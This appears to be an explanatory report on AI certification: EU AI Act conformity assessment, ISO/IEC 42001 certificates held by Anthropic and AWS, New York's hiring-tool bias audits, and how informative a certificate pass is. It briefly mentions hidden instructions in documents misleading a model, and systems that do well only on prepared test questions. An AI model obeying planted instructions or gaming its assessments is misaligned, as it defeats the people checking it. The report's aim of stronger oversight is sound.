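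The TÜV organisations' white paper points to a more natural division, in which specialists or public bodies could test the model and established companies could test what others build with it. This suits the companies' existing methods. For example, a hospital might use a frontier model only to sort referral letters into urgent and routine. Unlike the model, the sorting system has a single use, so an assessor can draw a random sample of letters, have doctors classify them, set a maximum share of urgent letters that the system may miss, and apply the same statistics as for scratched metal parts. TÜV AUSTRIA would have to extend its certificate beyond supervised learning, but it wouldn't need a new theory.

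The two kinds of tester would need to exchange information. If specialists find that hidden instructions in a document can mislead the model, the hospital's assessor should put such instructions into some of the test letters. Developers would also have to tell hospitals when they change the model. Many update models on their own schedule, so the hospital's contract should let it keep using the tested version until the assessor has repeated the test on the new one.

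The division works less well for general-purpose agents. An assistant that reads its owner's email, browses the web and makes purchases is a finished application, but it can be used for almost as many things as the underlying model. Nobody can draw a representative sample of everything its owner might ask, and its failures may take hours to develop. An assessor therefore needs much the same environments and skills to test it as to test a frontier model. If most applications become agents like this, the established companies will have to acquire those skills even if they never test a frontier model.

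## Does a certificate show how an AI system behaves?

Most AI certificates now on sale show that a company has procedures for managing AI, but reveal little about what its systems do. Critics therefore complain that assessors only tick boxes, confirming that a document exists without finding out whether the system works. That is fair criticism of some certificates. But replacing audits with tests wouldn't solve the problem, because a test covers one version of a system on one day. An informative certificate would need both audits and tests, and readers would also have to know how often systems fail.

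### What tests and audits each miss

Jacobs and colleagues judge procedures for assessing AI by whether the assessor examines the organisation behind the system as well as the system itself, and whether someone keeps checking while people use the system. Their objection to one-off tests also applies to one-off audits, because an assessor can find out only over time whether a company follows its own procedures.

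Suppose a hospital uses software that flags scans for urgent reading and learns from radiologists' corrections. The radiologists look hardest at the flagged scans, so the software gets few corrections for the tumours it failed to flag. It can slowly get worse at finding tumours like these. A test before the sale would miss this decline because it hadn't started yet. An auditor who visited a year later might find an excellent monitoring plan and never learn that the software had got worse.

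| Problem | Test of the system | Audit of the developer's processes |
|---|---|---|
| The version on sale misses too many tumours | Finds it, if the test scans are representative | Shows only whether the developer measured this |
| The software gets worse as it learns | Misses it, unless someone repeats the test | Shows whether the developer looks for it |
| Managers ignore bad test results | Misses it, unless the fault is still there | Can find it in the records |
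| Radiologists trust the software too much | Misses it, unless radiologists take part | Shows whether the developer collects reports from hospitals |

Jacobs and colleagues work for an accreditation body, which would oversee the assessors doing any extra work, so they have some interest in more thorough procedures. But they also warn manufacturers that, in many cases, a completed assessment doesn't justify concluding that a system meets all the mandatory safety requirements. The CE mark doesn't protect the manufacturer from product liability either.

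### What the final Article 43(3) requires

For AI in regulated products, Article 43(3) of the AI Act determines how much a notified body has to check the product and how much it has to check the manufacturer's organisation. Some product laws let a manufacturer combine Module B, in which a notified body approves a specimen, with Module C, in which the manufacturer checks its own production. Under the article's original wording, a manufacturer that used this combination did not need an outside audit of its quality management system.

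The Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus, which the Council of the EU has published, added the audit in a single sentence and dropped the list of checks on the system itself. Jacobs and colleagues objected that this would turn the old gap into its opposite. The enacted text avoids both gaps by naming the parts of Annex VII that apply:

- point 3, the audit of the quality management system
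- points 4.3 to 4.5, which cover the technical documentation, further tests and, as a last resort, access to the model
- one paragraph of point 4.6, on retraining a system whose training data were at fault
- point 5, the periodic audits after approval

In a recital, the European Union calls the change a "technical correction" that brings the assessment into line with what providers already had to do. This is accurate, since the Act always required a quality management system. But the correction is more important than its name suggests, because before it, the maker of some products could have had a poor system without any notified body checking it.

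The enacted text still doesn't guarantee that an outsider will run the system, so the Omnibus leaves this part of the box-ticking complaint unanswered. According to the European Commission's online copy of the procedure, *Annex VII*, a notified body can rely on the developer's tests at first and skip further tests in its periodic audits. An easily satisfied notified body could therefore comply by visiting the developer's offices and reading its documents and test results.

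Article 43(3) also leaves out point 4.7 of Annex VII, which requires a developer to tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance. The notified body then decides whether the system needs a new assessment. This protects people from a bad update to a face recognition system that a notified body has certified. For AI in products, the rules on changes come from the product law and from the Act's general rule on substantial modifications. The medical device rules require manufacturers to apply for approval of many changes, but when lawmakers wrote older product laws, they had little reason to consider a lift or a toy whose behaviour changes after the sale.

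### Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

The AI Act does not require a conformity assessment for frontier models, but some of their developers have bought a management-system certificate. Anthropic (2025) announced on 13 January 2025 that it had received one for ISO/IEC 42001. Schellman Compliance issued it, and the American accreditation body ANAB had checked and accredited Schellman.

The certificate covers Anthropic's "AI management system". Anthropic describes this as policies for developing AI responsibly, testing and monitoring to verify that systems behave as intended, information for users, and clear responsibilities. The certificate doesn't show which tests Anthropic ran, how its models performed, or whether the tests were hard enough to find a dangerous ability.

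The announcement doesn't list the products covered, so a customer has to check the certificate, which Anthropic provides through its Trust Center. On a help page, Anthropic lists the certificate for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work, and refers users of the consumer versions of Claude to a separate page.

The certificate also doesn't lapse when Anthropic releases a new model. This makes sense for a certificate about a company, and has the advantage that the auditor's visits continue whatever the company sells. But Anthropic can therefore release a model that no outsider has examined and still hold a valid certificate.

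The certificate implies little about particular events, as the leaks from Anthropic's security tests show. One of the four incidents happened in January 2026, a year after the announcement. This is consistent with the certificate, because a management system is supposed to find and correct mistakes, as Anthropic later did. But a customer who took the certificate as evidence that the tests were properly sealed would have been wrong.

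Anthropic called the certificate "independent validation" of its framework, which is reasonable. It also hoped the certificate would assure the public of its "strong commitment to AI safety". The certificate supports that claim less well, because an auditor can check whether a company follows a procedure but cannot measure its commitment.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is more specific about scope. It reports that its certificate, announced in November 2024, covers four services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. Bedrock gives customers access to models from several developers, so its inclusion doesn't mean that an auditor tested any particular model. A year later, AWS passed its first repeat audit with "no findings". This could mean that the company is well run or that the auditor didn't look very hard. To judge which is more likely, an outsider would need to know how often the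 same auditor reports findings at other companies.

Nobody appears to have measured whether companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate release safer AI than companies without one. The standard dates only from 2023. Certificates such as ISO 9001 for quality and ISO 14001 for environmental management have been around long enough to study, but simply comparing certified and uncertified companies would be misleading, because a well-run factory can get a certificate more easily and may already have had fewer faults. A convincing study would follow companies before and after certification and compare them with similar companies that never applied. It would also use fault records that the companies didn't write themselves, since a company can mislead its auditors, as PIP did.

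### New York's bias audits

New York City takes almost the opposite approach. It requires figures on what a tool does and awards no certificate. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. Employers must have the tools audited for bias, publish information about the audits, and notify the job candidates and employees affected, according to *NYC Local Law 144*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

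The main figure in such an audit is the impact ratio, the tool's selection rate for one group divided by its rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, but a job applicant still learns more about a tool's behaviour from the ratio than from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

Getting employers to comply has been difficult. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, concluded that the city's enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller found the city's reviews of employers inaccurate and criticised its handling of complaints. Cunningham and Witt (2026), two employment lawyers, also describe the gaps in enforcement as significant.

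AI Audits USA, a website about these audits, reports that the city examined 32 companies and found one problem. The state Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Some of the 17 may turn out to be lawful, but the two counts would hardly differ this much if the city's reviews had been thorough.

The city had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose that they used AI or didn't post an audit, according to 100 Percent Bronx (2025), a local blog that reprinted the Comptroller's newsletter. An employer whose tool has a poor ratio has a reason to stay silent, so the published audits probably make the tools look fairer than they are on average. The Comptroller's findings are about enforcement, so they don't show whether the audits reduced discrimination at employers that complied.

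AI Audits USA also cites a 2025 academic study of which firms produced the published reports. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting each produced about 20% and BABL AI about 16%, so three firms wrote more than half. None of the three is an established testing company. With so few auditors, comparing their methods should be fairly easy, but a mistake in one firm's method could affect a fifth of the reports.

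The EU could have the same problem, because a developer that ignores the law may not register its system in the EU database. Authorities will therefore also have to look for unregistered systems.

### What researchers mean by an AI audit

Academic work on AI audits has developed largely apart from the certification industry. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, searched 4,259 documents for audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together or how the system interacts with its surroundings. They found 58 publications, of which at most two (fewer than 5%) referred to an established standard or certification.

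The 95% figure from Davis and colleagues describes a young research field and doesn't measure the share of commercial AI audits that follow a standard. Nearly two thirds of the publications they reviewed propose a way of auditing and don't apply an existing one. They also excluded the standards of ISO and of the engineers' association IEEE from the review, and they ran their searches in November 2024, when ISO/IEC 42001 was still new.

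Their other results are more useful for judging certificates, because they suggest that tests often cover less than their names imply. Technical performance, the most common subject, appeared in 69% of the publications, but many of these reported the model's performance as the system's. One audit of systems for recognising melanoma, a skin cancer, used measures such as the share of melanomas the model catches. But a patient's safety also depends on whether the clinic's photographs resemble the test images and what the doctor does with the model's answer. Davis and colleagues cite an earlier survey of measures for responsible AI, in which more than 57% were aimed at the model and only 3% at the full system.

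Most of the audits were not independent, either. Over half of the publications didn't specify who the auditor was, and nearly three quarters described an internal approach. Davis and colleagues think access may explain this, because developers and managers already have the data and the model. An outside auditor may have to accept limits on access. The auditors of the hiring company Pymetrics examined a single product and left out other tools because they couldn't get access to them.

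Davis and colleagues contrast all this with aviation, where audits of how an aircraft's parts work together are compulsory. Independent auditors follow a recognised standard and test the whole system for faults that don't appear when parts are tested separately. Their opening example is a pair of Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. Boeing had changed the control software without adequate review, and pilots hadn't been trained to deal with its errors. Such accidents are rare in aviation, so the audits probably help a great deal. But they didn't prevent these two, even though aviation has decades of practice and far better standards than AI has.

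### How much a pass should change your mind

A certificate is informative if sound systems are much more likely to get it than unsound ones. Suppose a hospital is choosing diagnostic software, and a product is sound if it misses no more than an agreed share of tumours. Of 1,000 products on the market, 700 are sound and 300 are not. An assessor passes 95% of the sound products and 80% of the unsound ones.

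The assessor then passes 665 sound products and 240 unsound ones, 905 in all. The chance that a certified product is sound is 665 / 905, or about 73%. It was 70% before the hospital knew about the certificate, so the pass has added very little. The same calculation with stricter assessors gives quite different results:

| Share of unsound products that pass | Products that pass, out of 1,000 | Chance that a product is sound if it passes | Chance that it is sound if it fails |
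|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 905 | 73% | 37% |
| 40% | 785 | 85% | 16% |
| 10% | 695 | 96% | 11% |

The first row also shows that a failure can be informative when a pass is not. If the lenient assessor fails a product, the hospital should lower its confidence from 70% to 37%. But buyers rarely hear about failures, because companies don't publicize them.

All the figures are invented, and nobody knows what share of unsound systems pass real certification. To measure it, someone would have to submit systems with known faults to assessors and count how many pass. Regulators could do this more cheaply with AI than with most products, since they can plant a fault in a copy of a program without building anything. It would be a good way to check assessors, as long as they didn't know which systems had planted faults.

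### What process audits are good for

A defender of process audits could object that the example treats assessment as a single exam, when an audit also changes how a company works. To pass, a company has to record who approved a system, what data it used, which tests it ran and what it did about the results. Without those records, an investigator may never find out why a system failed. PIP's purchasing records, for example, contained evidence of its fraud.

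An audit of a developer's procedure for testing updates can also cover future versions of a system, whereas a test of today's model becomes less relevant with each update. For a developer that changes its software every few weeks, such an audit may be more useful than an excellent test of one version. The benefit depends on how good the developer's own tests are, so the auditor needs to understand them, not just confirm that they took place.

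Repeat visits also help, but they don't make up for a weak audit. If a product passes three audits by the lenient assessor in the example, and each audit is independent of the others, the chance that it is sound rises to about 80%. A single pass from the strictest assessor raises it to 96%, and the lenient one would need 14 independent audits to match that. Real repeat audits add even less, because an auditor who reads the same kind of documents each year will tend to miss the same faults.

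The defence therefore justifies keeping process audits, especially those the Omnibus added to Article 43(3), but not presenting a process certificate as evidence about a system's behaviour.

### What would make certificates more informative

Publishing failure rates would be the cheapest improvement, and even a single rate would put an upper limit on how much a certificate can show. Suppose again that 70% of products are sound, and that an assessor passes 99 out of every 100. Even if all the sound products pass, the chance that a certified product is sound is only 70 / 99, or about 71%, compared with 70% for products in general. A buyer who knew the pass rate could see, without knowing anything about the assessor's methods, that the certificate was almost worthless as a filter.

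An assessor's pass rate has to count first attempts. A good assessor may find serious faults in half of all systems, make the developers fix them, and eventually pass nearly every system. Its final pass rate would look like that of an assessor who checks nothing. A useful report would therefore give the numbers of applications, first-time passes, passes after corrections, refusals and withdrawals.

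The regulation of medical devices may provide a partial model for AI. A European Union regulation of May 2026 set more detailed rules for the notified bodies that assess devices, because these bodies had interpreted some requirements differently from one another. From 1 January 2028, they must publish a yearly report on their activities, according to GMP Publishing. If these reports included refusals to certify, lawmakers could copy the requirement for AI with little extra work.

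The European Commission could also use figures on how many systems fail an outside assessment, and why. Article 43(6) of the amended Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, lets the Commission extend assessment by notified bodies to the other uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. It must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Without such figures, the Commission would have to base that decision largely on what developers and testing companies tell it.

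Certificates would also be more informative if assessors set the pass mark before the test and published it with the result. Otherwise, a developer whose software catches 88% of tumours can argue afterwards that 85% was enough. TÜV AUSTRIA's method already requires minimum performance figures in advance. The pass mark should also name the groups of people and the conditions it applies to, because a good average can hide a bad result for one group. New York's audits report results by group but have no pass mark.

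Annex VII partly does this for the systems it covers directly. The certificate must state the assessor's conclusions and any conditions for its validity, and contain all relevant information for evaluating whether the system complies. If the certificate included the test results and pass marks, a buyer could decide whether the pass marks were strict enough for its own use. Article 43(3) doesn't extend this requirement to AI in products, where the content of a certificate depends on the relevant product law.

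The most valuable change would be to require assessors to test the system itself, in the version people are using, at the first assessment and at each periodic audit. The assessor could rerun just a small part of the developer's tests, chosen without warning, and add some new ones the developer hasn't seen. The repeated tests would show whether the developer reports its results honestly, and the new ones would show whether the system does well only on questions it was prepared for.

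Notified bodies may already run these tests under Annex VII, but a strict one risks losing clients to a competitor that skips them. Requiring all notified bodies to run the tests would remove that disadvantage. Article 43(5) allows the Commission to update Annex VII without a new law, but only in light of technical progress. Developers could argue that making tests compulsory is a political choice, not a technical update. If they were right, Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act.
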